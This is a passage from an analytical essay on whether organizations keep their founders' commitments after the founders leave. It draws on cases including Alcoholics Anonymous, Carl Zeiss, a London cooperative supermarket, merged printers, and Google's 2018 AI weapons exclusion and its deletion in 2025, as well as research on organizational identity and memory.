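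Retelling can even turn practical advice into a rule. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* describes experiments in which people passed a short text down chains of four. The opening texts, about an imaginary island, contained only warnings, such as that purple berries are poisonous to creatures called Glerks. In the first study, which had 368 complete chains, new norms emerged along the way. A founder's remark that a shortcut is dangerous might become a prohibition in much the same way. Kletz's slip-plates show that the opposite can also happen.

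### Alcoholics Anonymous and the National Council on Alcoholism

The closest comparison outside the laboratory is Harrison Trice and Janice Beyer's *Charisma and Its Routinization in Two Social Movement Organizations* (1986), which examined two American organizations that had charismatic founders and dealt with alcoholism. Bill Wilson and Robert Smith founded Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) in 1935 as a fellowship in which drinkers help one another to stop. In 1944, Marty Mann, who had recovered through AA, started what became the National Council on Alcoholism to persuade the public that alcoholism was a treatable disease.

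Trice and Beyer concluded that AA had turned its founder's charisma into lasting arrangements much more successfully than the Council had. They identified five elements of successful routinization:

- an administration, separate from the founder, that puts the programme into practice;
- rites and ceremonies that transfer some of the charisma to other members;
- written and oral traditions that carry the founder's message;
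- a successor who resembles the founder and commands similar respect;
- continued attachment to the original mission.

AA began much of this while its founders, Wilson and Smith, were alive. According to *Alcoholics Anonymous*, it grew from isolated local groups into a nationwide organization between 1940 and 1950, while Wilson worked out the principles that became its Twelve Traditions. By 1950, about 100,000 recovered alcoholics belonged. Smith died that year and Wilson in 1971. *Twelve Defining Moments in AA History* (2008) puts membership at nearly 2 million, in more than 106,000 local groups.

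Under the Traditions, AA groups decline outside contributions and do not lend the AA name to other enterprises, although an organization of that size could presumably raise a good deal of money both ways. The Traditions also describe leaders as servants who do not govern. Wilson passed responsibility to a conference of members' delegates in 1955, so AA managed without a single successor in his image. Members still repeat the founding experience every week, with no founder present, by telling their own stories of drinking and recovery at meetings.

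A comparison of two organizations cannot show which of the five elements mattered, and these two were also different kinds of organization. A campaigning council with professional staff has no natural equivalent of the AA meeting, and a company is more like the Council in this respect. Later work has not answered the question. *How is charisma routinized?*, a dissertation that turned Trice and Beyer's theory into a computer simulation, quotes two leadership theorists who wrote in 1998 that "we know almost nothing" about the subject. The simulation can show how the elements would interact if the theory were right, but its data came from one case study.

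### When the organization survives and the cause changes

Routinization may preserve the organization but sacrifice its original purpose. Weber described charisma as hostile to ordinary economic life and wrote that a movement must lose this hostility to become permanent, which means adapting to whatever funds it. He thought some of the original spirit would survive in the officeholders' sense of honour, but that is much less than the founder's mission.

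His younger colleague Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that even socialist parties committed to democracy end up under the control of a few leaders. A large party needs full-time officials, who acquire skills and contacts that ordinary members lack. They also come to depend on the party for their income and status, so they avoid risks that might destroy it, and preserving the party becomes an end in itself. Michels's main example was the German Social Democratic Party, which had long opposed war between the European powers. In August 1914, a year after the death of its veteran leader August Bebel, its members of parliament voted to fund Germany's war effort. Their reasons included a belief that Russia was the aggressor and a fear that the government would suppress the party.

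Sociologists call this goal displacement. *Uninhibited Institutionalisms* notes that the organizations Selznick and his colleagues studied often became institutionalized in a form quite different from their original purpose. One example is the Townsend movement, which Sheldon Messinger described in a 1955 study. The movement began in the 1930s as a campaign for old-age pensions, and as its cause faded it turned increasingly to social activities and selling products to its members.

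The history of the American semiconductor consortium SEMATECH can count as a success or a failure. Beyer and Browning (1999), in *Transforming an industry in crisis*, recount how industry leaders presented their future as a fight for survival against an unprincipled adversary, and how the resulting charisma became routine. *Terminating Institutionalized Termination* (2011) follows the consortium from 1980 to 1995 and examines why a temporary project became a permanent organization. Permanence may have served SEMATECH's purpose if that was to strengthen the industry, but if the commitment was to finish the job and close, routinization defeated that commitment.

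In *Becoming Bureaucratic*, Awbrey (2008) found that internal problems, contests over legitimacy and an uncertain environment had turned even AA, along with Narcotics Anonymous, from an unusual organization into a bureaucratic one that resembled its surroundings.

One reply is that an organization can change its form without abandoning its cause. AA can have offices and procedures and still refuse outside money, and the procedures may allow it to do so consistently. Michels's mechanism also depends on what officials stand to gain, which founders can influence. AA's Traditions reduce the money and power available to its leaders. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described another exception in *Union Democracy* (1956). The International Typographical Union, which represented American printers, had two established internal parties that regularly defeated each other in elections,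 so its officials could not treat their posts as permanent. Such exceptions are rare enough that Michels was probably right about the general tendency, but they count against his claim that it is a law.

The objection is also weaker against a narrow restraint than against a broad mission. A successor can redefine "putting customers first" almost without limit, but has much less room to reinterpret "never sell the entry records", and an outsider can check whether that rule is kept. However, a precise rule becomes outdated more easily. If Alder's locks start recognizing faces, its founder's pledge may not cover the images. Someone then needs the authority to extend the rule, and a person who can extend it by the proper procedure can usually repeal it the same way.

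## What has been observed in organizations after their founders left?

When Ernst Abbe wrote the statutes of the German optical firm Carl Zeiss in the 1890s, he wanted the firm to stay in work that depended on science, but he could not know what that work would be in fifty years. He confined the firm to branches of optics, glassmaking, instrument making and related industries that kept technology closely linked to science, rather than to a list of products that could become outdated. He permanently barred it from any other kind of business, even as an investment.

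The Zeiss case covers an unusually long period after the founders left. Researchers have also looked more closely at a London supermarket, two American printers and a Swiss training company.

### Carl Zeiss from 1846 to 1990

Carl Zeiss opened a microscope workshop in Jena in 1846. Lens makers then worked by trial and error. Zeiss disliked this and asked a local mathematician to find a better method, but the attempt failed. Abbe, a physics professor, joined the firm in 1866, and by 1872 he could design a microscope by calculation. Abbe took over the firm when Zeiss died in 1888. In 1891 he transferred its ownership to the Carl Zeiss Foundation, which he had set up and whose statutes bind the firm's managers.

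Becker (2025), in *Mechanisms of Organizational Imprinting*, used more than 300 documents from company archives to trace how the two men's habits became the firm's. Their two blueprints were to make everything with high precision and to design products by scientific calculation. The blueprints in the Stanford study concern how to organize and employ people. These concern how to do the work, but they also shaped the firm's structure. Between 1872 and 1889 the firm grew from fewer than 40 employees to more than 350, and a single craftsman no longer built a whole microscope. Abbe had some people specialize in calculating lenses and others in drawing plans or measuring parts, and he gave each group its own office. Later managers added more such offices, and the firm had two calculation offices by 1899 and five by 1943.

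Both men also taught in person, and Zeiss could be harsh. While inspecting the shop floor in about 1885, he silently examined a worker's microscope stands, told him to carry them to the anvil, and smashed them with a hammer. Abbe questioned a young manager named Max Fischer for two hours a day for two years about everything Fischer had done, down to how each letter would strike its recipient. According to a company document, Fischer knew exactly what Abbe would have approved of in new situations. Other managers took Abbe as a model. His successors on the board combined scientific work with running the factory and the business, as he had.

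Abbe had designed products scientifically for two decades before he wrote the practice into the statutes. This order fits Schein's view that written principles work mainly by supporting what a founder already does. The statutes run to 122 paragraphs, one of which requires the top management board to include at least one scientific expert. Abbe added a 58-page commentary explaining his motives.

### What survived the war at Zeiss

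The Second World War deprived Zeiss of much of what might have preserved these habits, including its patent documents, technical drawings and many employees. In 1945 the US Army moved 77 of the most important staff out of Jena, which was about to join the Soviet zone. They started a second Zeiss firm in West Germany, while the original firm continued in the East. Both firms again set up calculation offices, drawing offices and measurement units. The western firm trained new eyeglass makers to the strictest standards of precision, although it could have relaxed them in the difficult years after the war.

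The eastern authorities nationalized the Jena firm in 1948 and suspended the statutes there, which created a rough natural experiment. Research by Kogut and Zander, cited by Becker, found that four decades after the split the two firms were still patenting in the same technical classes, with a correlation of 0.93. The legal force of the statutes cannot fully explain this, since they no longer bound the eastern firm. But two optical firms that began with the same products would probably patent in similar fields. A comparison with an unrelated optical firm would help show how much of the match comes from the founders.

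A smaller detail suggests the written rule did matter. Top management always included a scientist, except in the eastern firm's last years, when the rule no longer applied there.

People at Zeiss also defended the foundation at some risk to themselves. In 1933 the Nazi administration ordered managers to replace the foundation's representative with a loyalist and to change its statutes. The managers filed a formal complaint, although a local party leader had threatened them with a concentration camp. The foundation survived, but the managers had to accept changes to the statutes, which they reversed once the regime fell. In 1947, employees' petitions helped block a first attempt to nationalize the Jena firm. The two firms merged after German reunification in 1990 and restored the foundation. Its statutes, updated in 2004, are still in force.

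Becker chose Zeiss because it was an extreme case of persistence, so it can show how founders' habits might last but not how often they do. The break in 1945 was less complete than it looks, since the 77 people who started the western firm had worked under the old arrangements. Customers also paid for precision. Albert Einstein judged in 1925 that only Zeiss could build a certain gyroscope accurately enough. A manager with no loyalty to Abbe might have kept both blueprints just to make money.

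The ban on unrelated business looks more like a restraint. Abbe's successor, Siegfried Czapski, said the firm cared less about a new product's expected profit than about what it could learn from designing it. But Becker does not estimate how much profit the ban cost.

### A supermarket whose founders left within a year

Three founders opened The People's Supermarket, a food cooperative in London, in May 2010 to sell local food and offer an alternative to the big chains. All three left within a year, so they had much less time to train their successors than Zeiss and Abbe, who had decades. In *Doing Good while Making Profit*, De Cuyper (2016) studied what happened next, drawing on 24 interviews and a year of volunteering in the shop from January 2014.

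The founders had never quite agreed on what the shop was for. One hoped to change politics, another wanted to bring healthy food to the neighbourhood, and the third wanted to prove that such a business could succeed on a high street. This vagueness attracted people with different causes. Some joined to build a local community, some because every member had a vote, and others for environmental reasons. De Cuyper found that members projected their own aims onto the shop, came to share some of them, and then built these into its policies and public image.

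*Imprinting Beyond the Founding Phase* (De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips, 2020), the published version of the research, gives managers a larger role. Members reinforced the founders' imprint from below, while new leaders and outside conditions reshaped it. The result was a "sedimented imprint", built up in layers over time. The original imprint lasted, but its function and expression changed.

A promise could last in the same way but restrict the company much less than before. Long after Birch's founder retires, staff might still recite the pledge never to sell entry records, while managers interpret it as allowing sales of records with the names removed.

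The thesis had described managers' influence on the supermarket as limited, so research on one small shop produced two rather different models within four years. Both models rely on people's memories for the period when the founders left, about three years before the fieldwork began. The members also cared more about the cause than about money, which few companies can expect of their staff.

### Former leaders as "organizational ghosts"

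Employees can also keep a former leader's values alive by asking what that person would have done. Bednar and Brown, in *Organizational Ghosts*, observed this during the merger of two American book printers, Edwards Brothers and Malloy. The researchers spent 21 days on site and asked 20 current employees of each firm to tell its history along a blank timeline. The employees named 106 former members in total. Only two, both former chief executives, came up in every interview at their own firm: Martin "Marty" Edwards at Edwards Brothers and Herb Upton at Malloy.

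Bednar and Brown define an organizational ghost as a former member whom people see as embodying the organization's values and identity. A ghost can still be alive, as Upton was at 87, 15 years after he retired. Edwards had died in 2006. Neither man founded his firm, although Upton bought Malloy in 1960, the year it was established, and ran it for almost forty years.

Both had handed over to sons who kept up many of their habits, such as walking the factory floor and greeting workers by name. Objects also helped, such as the life-size cardboard figures of Upton that displayed the monthly results at Malloy, with a smiling face for a good month and a stern one for a bad month.

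Staff used these memories to judge current decisions. When John Edwards took a risk, his executives told him that his father would be rolling in his grave. Edwards worked in the office that his father, uncle and grandfather had used, and he called the thought of being the one to ruin the company "a pretty powerful motivator". Such reminders could restrain a leader without any written rule. But the researchers relied mostly on interviews, so it is hard to tell how often reminders changed a decision.

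The same memories also made change easier. When the firms announced the merger, they sent out a newsletter with pictures of both former leaders and quotations from them. Upton, who was still alive, supported the merger. Marty Edwards had been dead for several years, so the newsletter reprinted a letter on teamwork that he had written in the 1980s. An executive nevertheless told the researchers that the merger had both men's "blessing", and some employees found the pictures reassuring. A successor who wanted to drop a restraint set by a founder could use the founder's words in the same way.

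People can also remember a leader selectively. Employees described Marty Edwards as strict but caring, although he had scaled back health benefits and pension promises.

Bednar and Brown expect a ghost to fade as the people who knew the leader leave, unless others work to keep the memory alive. Long tenures made these printers good places to study ghosts. Employees at Edwards Brothers had been there for more than ten years on average, and Malloy's customer service staff for more than 25. The merged firm closed after six years, so nobody could see whether either man's influence would have outlasted the people who remembered him.

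### When managers brought a founder's values back

Managers at a Swiss training and coaching firm revived its founder's ways after much of the staff had left. Galois-Faurie, Barros and Grima (2022), in *Of ‘spectres’ and ‘ghosts’*, call the firm Company C and its founder Eric C. He started it in 1971, scripted its courses almost to the minute and decided how consultants should dress. Staff were proud to work there despite the strict rules. In 1995 he sold his shares to a Dutch group and left.

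The new managers relaxed the dress code and gave teams more freedom, and people began to describe the firm as a family. Galois-Faurie and colleagues call the founder a "spectre" in this period, meaning a loose point of reference that employees could adapt or reject. In 2008 an economic crisis led the firm to cut a quarter of its workforce, and its leaders began a buyout to give employees full ownership. Two years later, they announced a "first-class strategy" based on the founder's legacy, with more emphasis on profit, hierarchy and formal dress. The researchers call the founder at this stage a "ghost", meaning a version of the past that leaders impose on the present.

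The researchers interviewed 38 people, of whom 12 had joined under the founder, 19 in the years after he left and 7 since 2008. Many of those who had known him missed the old prestige and thought standards had slipped. Those who came later were attached to the family atmosphere and felt that the new strategy threatened it. Someone hired in 2004 had known only the relaxed firm, so the founder's rules were an unwelcome change. However, one employee from the founder's time thought the words "first class" were arrogant.

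Both sides could claim to be loyal to the founder because he had taught a "passion for people" as well as a strong focus on profit. Some employees complained that the new strategy pursued profit at the expense of people. Leaders who promise to return to a founder's values may have to choose between those values. The basic mission of changing how people behave at work lasted throughout, perhaps because clients were paying for it.

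The company had asked for the research, and its marketing director arranged the interviews. Interviewees were recalling events from up to forty years earlier, and people who most disliked the founder or the changes after him may have left before the interviews.

### Written rules and the people who interpreted them

| Organization | Who or what carried the values | What people wrote down | What later people reinterpreted |
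|---|---|---|---|
| Zeiss | Trained successors, specialist offices and the foundation that owned the firm | Detailed statutes and the reasons for them | Which new fields, such as lasers, fitted the founders' approach |
| The People's Supermarket | Members and staff who joined for the cause | Few formal procedures | What it meant to be a "social" business |
| Edwards Brothers and Malloy | Long-serving staff and the leaders' sons | Company histories and a few sayings | Whether the old leaders would have backed a merger |
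| Company C | A company university, early employees and, later, new managers | Course scripts, dress rules and a mission statement | Which of the founder's values mattered most |

Zeiss had the most detailed rules, and Abbe's successors seem to have reinterpreted them the least. Detailed rules weren't enough at Company C, where managers loosened them soon after Eric C left. The difference is likely due in part to ownership, since Abbe gave his firm to a foundation whose statutes bound the managers, while Eric C sold his to outsiders who had no evident duty to keep his rules. Abbe also spent years teaching the people who would apply the statutes, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the foundation from that of the teaching.

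These cases mostly concern ways of working, the treatment of staff or a general ethic. None of the studies covers successors who watched a competitor grow rich from something their founder had forbidden. The managers at Zeiss accepted serious personal danger in 1933, but they were defending the foundation's independence rather than turning down profitable business.

All of these researchers also studied organizations that a founder or former leader had visibly shaped, which makes the survivorship problem worse than in the Stanford study. A better test would record what a group of firms had promised by the time their founders left and then follow all of them, including those that closed.

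## Does a firm's sense of what it is hold its promises in place?

Employees at Company C argued about dress rules and profit, and also about what kind of firm they worked for. The theory of organizational identity grew out of a similar argument at the University of Illinois, where a proposed budget cut of just two percent provoked a fierce debate. *Organizational culture and identity at Bang & Olufsen* (Ravasi and Schultz, 2012) quotes a participant who asked whether people would still think of the place as the University of Illinois if it dropped its aviation programme or cut back its advice to farmers.

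Budget cuts at a university caused more anger than their size could explain. Albert and Whetten (1985), in *Organizational identity*, attributed the anger to people's fear that the cuts would erode the university's identity, meaning what they saw as central, distinctive and enduring about it, and by extension their own.

### When identity settles a decision

David Whetten later called these self-definitions a "court of last resort", to which members appeal when technical or economic arguments cannot settle a choice. By 2006 he was treating them as binding. As Ravasi (2016) summarizes his view in *Organizational Identity, Culture, and Image*, a firm defines itself partly by its category, such as bank or university, and partly by features that distinguish it from others in that category. On this view, it has to meet the expectations of its category, act in character and honour its own past.

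Suppose a data broker offers Birch, the imaginary lock maker, a third of its yearly profit for its entry records. If the pledge not to sell them is a policy, the finance director can estimate how many customers would leave and compare that loss with the offer, and Birch would sell if the offer were high enough. But if everyone at Birch thinks of it as the lock maker that keeps its customers' secrets, selling the records would make it a different firm. Most of them would reject the idea before anyone worked out the figures, and doubling the offer would not make the sale more suitable.

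For years, people at the Swedish truck maker Scania refused to stop making trucks with a bonnet in front of the cab, whatever the commercial case, because they believed the design was central to how employees and customers defined the company. Staff at the Swedish bank Handelsbanken first saw internet banking as a threat to independent branches and close contact with customers, but later developed ways of offering it that preserved both.

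Identity seems to protect some practices better than others. Anna Canato, Davide Ravasi and Nelson Phillips studied the manufacturer 3M between 2002 and 2007, as it introduced Six Sigma, a method of reducing defects through measurement. The culture proved easier to change than earlier research had suggested, but employees resisted more once the changes seemed to threaten what they thought 3M stood for. This evidence suggests that a restraint is safest when staff think it defines the company, and that it matters less whether that belief is tacit or openly stated.

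Whetten's comparison of a firm's identity to a court of last resort also suggests a weakness. Such a court hears only the cases that other courts could not settle, so managers may never consult the firm's identity when the commercial argument looks decisive, which is when a restraint most needs protection. Scania's refusal is a counterexample, but it concerned the shape of a truck, and customers may have liked that shape.

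### How a label can stay while its meaning changes

Gioia, Schultz and Corley (2000), in *Organizational identity, image, and adaptive instability*, denied that identity endures in the way Albert and Whetten had supposed. In their view, the words people use to describe their organization tend to last, but the meaning of those words shifts. Much of this shift comes from outside the organization. If newspapers portray a company badly, its members ask whether they are what they say they are, and they may change their conduct or their idea of the company. Gioia and colleagues thought this instability was useful because it helps organizations change.

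The same flexibility makes identity unreliable for keeping a restraint in place. A leader who wants to drop the restraint can present the new policy as what the firm has always stood for, rewriting its history if necessary. Staff who would have fought an open break with the past may then accept the change.

Bang & Olufsen, a Danish maker of expensive audio and video equipment, shows how a company's identity can help it resist pressure, and how that identity can also change. In the early 1970s, dealers pressed the company to imitate Japanese technology and design. *Strategies of Alignment* (Ravasi and Phillips, 2011) reports that its managers refused because they believed its market position depended on being an alternative to the Japanese. Later that decade, the managers first wrote down what made the company distinctive, in seven "Corporate Identity Components" that included domesticity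 and inventiveness.

Sales fell abruptly in 1990 and 1991. A new chief executive, Anders Knutsen, closed two factories and laid off more than 700 of the 3,100 employees, but sales still did not grow. He then had the company reconsider what it stood for. Its managers later summed this up as "Excellence, Synthesis, and Poetry", so within about a generation the company had two official statements of what it stood for.

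Ravasi and Schultz (2006), in *Responding to Organizational Identity Threats*, found that when a company's identity was threatened, its leaders drew on its culture, first to work out for themselves what the company was and then to persuade everyone else. They looked to established practices and products to answer "Who are we, really?". This probably limits how much leaders can redefine the company, since a new definition has to fit products that everyone can see, though leaders also choose which products to point to.

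People's rank affects how they see their firm's identity. In 2004, Kevin Corley found that employees lower in the hierarchy tended to base a firm's identity on its culture, while top managers saw it as growing out of strategy. Similarly, when the chief executive of the brewer Carlsberg wanted it to behave more like a company selling fast-moving consumer goods, employees saw this as a betrayal of craftsmanship and local roots. If this pattern is common, the people most attached to an old restraint often have the least power to keep it.

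A successor may not share their predecessors' attachment to the firm's identity. Antoine Riboud was young when he took control of a French family glassmaker, which he turned into the food company Danone. Hamid Bouchikhi, a management scholar, told Knowledge at Wharton that Riboud was not personally invested in the firm's identity as a glassmaker. The change happened through gradual acquisitions over two decades, so probably no one ever had to make a single decision to stop being a glassmaker.

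Neither theory predicts whether a threatened firm will reaffirm its identity or change deeply. Ravasi concluded that researchers had seen threats lead to both outcomes and could not yet explain the difference.

### Pressure from outsiders

Outsiders can also hold a firm to what it has claimed to be. Customers and investors sort firms into categories and expect certain conduct from each. Not fitting in can lower a firm's share price. In a 1999 study of American public companies, Ezra Zuckerman found that a company's shares traded at a discount if the analysts who specialized in its industries did not cover it.

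Zuckerman found a penalty for firms that were hard to classify, but a firm that breaks a promise may face a much smaller one. Most companies that openly missed their 2020 emissions targets saw no significant reaction from investors or the press.

The pressure should be weak when the people who disapprove are not the people who pay the firm. An organic grocer that sells sprayed apples loses the shoppers who came for organic food. A search company that works for an army may upset its users, but few of them chose its search engine for the company's views on war, and the company may gain a defence ministry as a customer.

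Vague categories also weaken the pressure. An inspector can test whether an apple is organic, but nobody can remove a company from a list of "responsible" AI developers, because there is no such list. If several competitors drop the same restraint at about the same time, outsiders may also come to expect less of all of them.

Investors who disapprove also need some way to act. When the founders hold most of the votes, other shareholders can do little except complain or sell.

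### Google from "Don't be evil" to the weapons exclusion

When Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, took the company public in 2004, Page told investors in the *Founders' IPO Letter* that Google was "not a conventional company". Under the heading "Don't be evil", he wrote that a company that does good things for the world would serve shareholders better in the long term, "even if we forgo some short term gains". His examples were unbiased search results and clearly labelled advertisements. He did not mention weapons in that section.

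The founders also arranged to keep control. New investors got shares with one vote each, while many existing shareholders held shares with ten. Page, Brin and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, would together control 37.6 percent of the votes, and executives and directors as a group would control 61.4 percent. Page presented this as a way to protect Google's most distinctive characteristics, but in practice it protected the judgment of whoever held the votes.

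Google's motto, "don't be evil", became less prominent over time. In 2015, Google reorganized under a new parent company, Alphabet, which told employees in its code of conduct to "do the right thing". In spring 2018, Google moved its motto from the opening of its own code to the last line.

By then employees were using the motto against management. Google had developed AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the next month. The petitioners argued that Google should not be in the business of war, and that it could not excuse the work by pointing to other technology firms, because its history and motto set it apart.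 Whetten had almost exactly this kind of appeal in mind.

Google decided not to renew the contract, as AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) reported. On June 7, Pichai published a set of AI principles. Page was still chief executive of Alphabet, and he and Brin almost certainly held a majority of its votes. An undated shareholder proposal, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, puts their joint share at 52 percent, and the figure was about the same in 2026.

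The principles Google published contained both a balancing test and a flat refusal. Where a technology was likely to cause overall harm, Google would proceed only if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. But it would not design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people, whatever the benefits. It would continue to work with armed forces in other areas, including cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. Pichai linked the principles to the founders' letter of 2004, citing its promise to think long term but not "Don't be evil".

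The refusal meant giving up some business. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018), then head of the cloud business, acknowledged that Google would not pursue certain government contracts. That October, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, although it also lacked some of the certifications the contract required.

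### The DeepMind founders and the change of February 2025

The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had taken a stronger position. TIME reported in 2024 that the laboratory's leaders had got Google to promise at the sale never to use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. In July 2018, its three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

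In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military customers. According to TIME, they had received no meaningful response by August.

On February 4, 2025, Google deleted the list of applications it would not pursue. Pichai still ran Google, and Alphabet's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025) records that he had also been chief executive of Alphabet since December 2019. Page and Brin no longer held executive posts, but they were directors and almost certainly still had most of the votes. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Hassabis, by then head of Google DeepMind, wrote the blog post explaining the new approach.

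Google's *Responsible AI* gave several reasons for updating the principles. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and governments and international bodies had published common standards for it. It also described a global competition for leadership in AI, said democracies should win it, and called for companies and governments that shared democratic values to build AI that "supports national security".

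The first two reasons do little to explain the deletion. A company cannot control every use of a general-purpose technology, but the 2018 rule covered only technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people. The national security argument does bear on weapons, and it could have persuaded someone who sincerely opposed weapons work in 2018. But it does not show that the company needed to drop the whole exclusion, since the company could have made an exception for defensive systems or for certain governments.

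Google replaced the refusal with a promise to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of specific work "substantially outweigh" the potential risks. That phrase comes from the 2018 rule on harmful technologies, and after the change the same test applied to weapons.

Reporters noticed what Google had removed, although the company did not draw attention to it (Bicheno, 2025, *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*). It is hard to tell from Alphabet's share price whether investors cared, because the company reported lower-than-forecast earnings just afterwards (Kollewe, 2025, *Google owner drops pledge not to use AI for making weapons*).

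### Which account fits Google better

Whetten's account fits the events of 2018 fairly well. Employees objected that the work was wrong for a company like Google, and its leaders gave up a contract and put a refusal in writing. But the employees also had bargaining power, because skilled AI researchers were scarce and some staff had already resigned. Management might have given in to the same threat even if no one had mentioned the motto.

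Gioia and colleagues' account fits the whole period better. Google's leaders never said it had become a different kind of company. They called the change an update and kept the name "AI Principles", so someone who knew only the name would have thought nothing had changed. A year later, Google (2026) still described its work as "guided by our AI Principles".

Google's employees and executives probably had different ideas of what the company was, as Corley's research would suggest, and the executives could edit the principles. Thousands of employees had said that military work would betray what Google was. The leaders may never have seen the weapons exclusion as part of Google's identity, since it was less than seven years old, management had adopted it under pressure, and the founders had not mentioned it in 2004. A defender of Whetten could argue from these facts that the exclusion was never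 part of Google's identity at all. But counting a restraint as part of a firm's identity only when it survives would repeat the circular reasoning found in some imprinting research.

Identity is only part of the explanation under either theory. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is tiny next to Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion, but Alphabet may have expected much more military business to follow. A company could win such a contract without giving up every limit, since Anthropic continued to refuse certain military uses.

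A change of leader explains little here. Pichai ran Google both when it adopted the exclusion and when it removed it, and Page and Brin could probably have blocked the removal. Hassabis had signed a 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons and later helped explain why the company no longer ruled out weapons in general. He did not necessarily break the pledge, since it covered only autonomous weapons.

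Google never had to repeal "Don't be evil" because the motto was so broad. The weapons exclusion was more precise, so Google had to delete it to stop being bound by it, and the press reported the deletion the same day.

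## How do firms remember the reasons for their rules, and how do they forget?

Google's managers knew what the weapons exclusion was for when they deleted it, but people often drop rules without knowing why the firm adopted them. Researchers study this as a problem of organizational memory, the knowledge of the past held in a firm's people, habits, buildings and files. The term is a metaphor, because it always takes a person to know the past, act on it or look it up.

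### What a founder takes away and leaves behind

*Organizational Memory* (1991), by James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson, gives the standard list of places where firms keep this knowledge, five inside the firm and one outside it. The table applies the list to a firm whose founder bans the sale of customer records and then leaves.

| Where the memory lies | What it can hold | What goes with the founder | What stays |
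|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | What happened and why | The founder's own account of the reasons | Colleagues' recollections, until they leave too |
| Culture | Stories and shared assumptions | The person who could correct a story | The stories, which may drift |
| Procedures | How people do the work | The person who ruled on exceptions | Checklists and approval steps |
| Structure | Who may decide what | An informal veto | Posts and reporting lines |
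| Physical layout | Cues in rooms and equipment | Very little | A locked records room |
| Outside archives | Press reports, regulators' files, the recollections of former staff | Nothing; the founder joins this group | Evidence that anyone can consult |

People can learn what to do from procedures, posts and locked rooms, but seldom why. When a founder leaves, the firm therefore tends to keep a rule but lose the reason for it. Founders can prevent this by writing their reasons down, as Ernst Abbe did in his commentary on the Zeiss statutes, but somebody still has to read them. Storage is rarely the obstacle; *Intentional Forgetting in Organizations* points out that firms have had enough room for their records for decades and keep adding to them. A founder's memo may still exist, but on a server that nobody has searched since the founder left.

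### Routines keep the lesson and lose the history

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that firms hold much of their working knowledge in routines and keep it mainly by using it. The last factory making Polaroid film, for example, was about to close in 2008 when an Austrian entrepreneur, Florian Kaps, took it over with a few experienced staff. According to César Hidalgo's essay *How economies forget* in the Financial Times, the new company had the original equipment but still needed years to make high-quality colour film again.

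Nelson and Winter's idea suggests that firms will find restraints harder to remember than routine tasks such as daily inspections, because staff practise a refusal only when someone asks for the forbidden thing. Nobody has ever offered to buy entry records from Alder, the imaginary lock maker, so its staff have never practised refusing. Alder could give them some practice by checking every year who has received records and why.

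Nelson and Winter also described routines as a truce. Departments stop fighting over who decides what and settle into a pattern, and people avoid changes that might restart the fight. A restraint could last for this reason even if everyone had forgotten its purpose.

Barbara Levitt and James March argue in *Organizational Learning* (1988) that routines can outlast the people who devised them because newcomers learn them through training and imitation. But newcomers lack the experience that led to the routines, so the reasons for them can be lost. People also often credit a success to whatever they happened to be doing at the time, so a routine may be based on a wrong lesson, and its age is weak evidence that it is a good one.

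In *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (2003), Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland distinguished the idea of a routine, which is what people have in mind when they talk about "the hiring process", from its performance, which is what particular people do on a particular day. Feldman had earlier spent four years observing the student housing department of an American university, where staff kept altering their routines after seeing the results. No description covers every case, so people improvise, and improvisations that catch on can change the idea as well.

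Suppose Alder requires two people to approve any export of entry records because an employee once sent a customer's records to a private detective. Twenty years later, the manual is unchanged and staff can describe the required routine accurately, but the second person approves the whole week's exports every Friday without opening a file. An auditor who read the manual and interviewed the staff would find nothing wrong unless they also watched the Friday approvals.

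### When a rule outlasts its reason

People who follow a rule without knowing its reason can't recognize the cases it was meant to catch. Nobody at Alder now remembers the detective. The second approver checks that the form is complete, because nobody has explained what else to look for. If the same detective wrote in again with a complete form, the request would probably be approved.

They also can't easily defend it. A new operations manager might add up the hours spent on approvals, look for incidents in the past twenty years and find none. That could mean the rule is pointless or that it has worked. Someone who knew about the detective would raise the second possibility, but a manager who knows only the hours spent and the lack of incidents will probably abolish the rule.

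But people sometimes keep following a rule without knowing the reason for it. Participants in Zucker's experiment kept repeating a Light Operator's estimates, which took no effort, whereas fitting the slip-plates in Kletz's case took time. This suggests that people don't question an unexplained rule until it gets in their way. If so, a firm most needs to remember the reasons for a commitment when it becomes burdensome, which may be decades after the founder has gone.

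One objection to recording reasons is that a successor can argue against them. If Alder's founder wrote that no software could reliably remove names from the records, a successor could buy software that does so and claim that the founder would no longer object. A rule that only says "never" is harder to reason away, but it is easy to dismiss as an old man's quirk, and it gives nobody a way to tell when it has become obsolete. Recording the reason is probably still better, because a successor then has to show that it no longer applies.

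### How quickly experience fades

Economists have measured forgetting most closely in factories and shipyards. During the Second World War, American yards built 2,708 cargo ships under the Liberty programme, nearly all to the same design. Output per worker rose quickly, and the standard explanation was that yards learned by building. Economists usually estimate such learning by counting every ship a yard has built, which gives old experience the same weight as recent experience.

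Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990), in *The Persistence of Learning in Industrial Settings*, let older experience count for less:

experience this month = λ × experience last month + ships built this month

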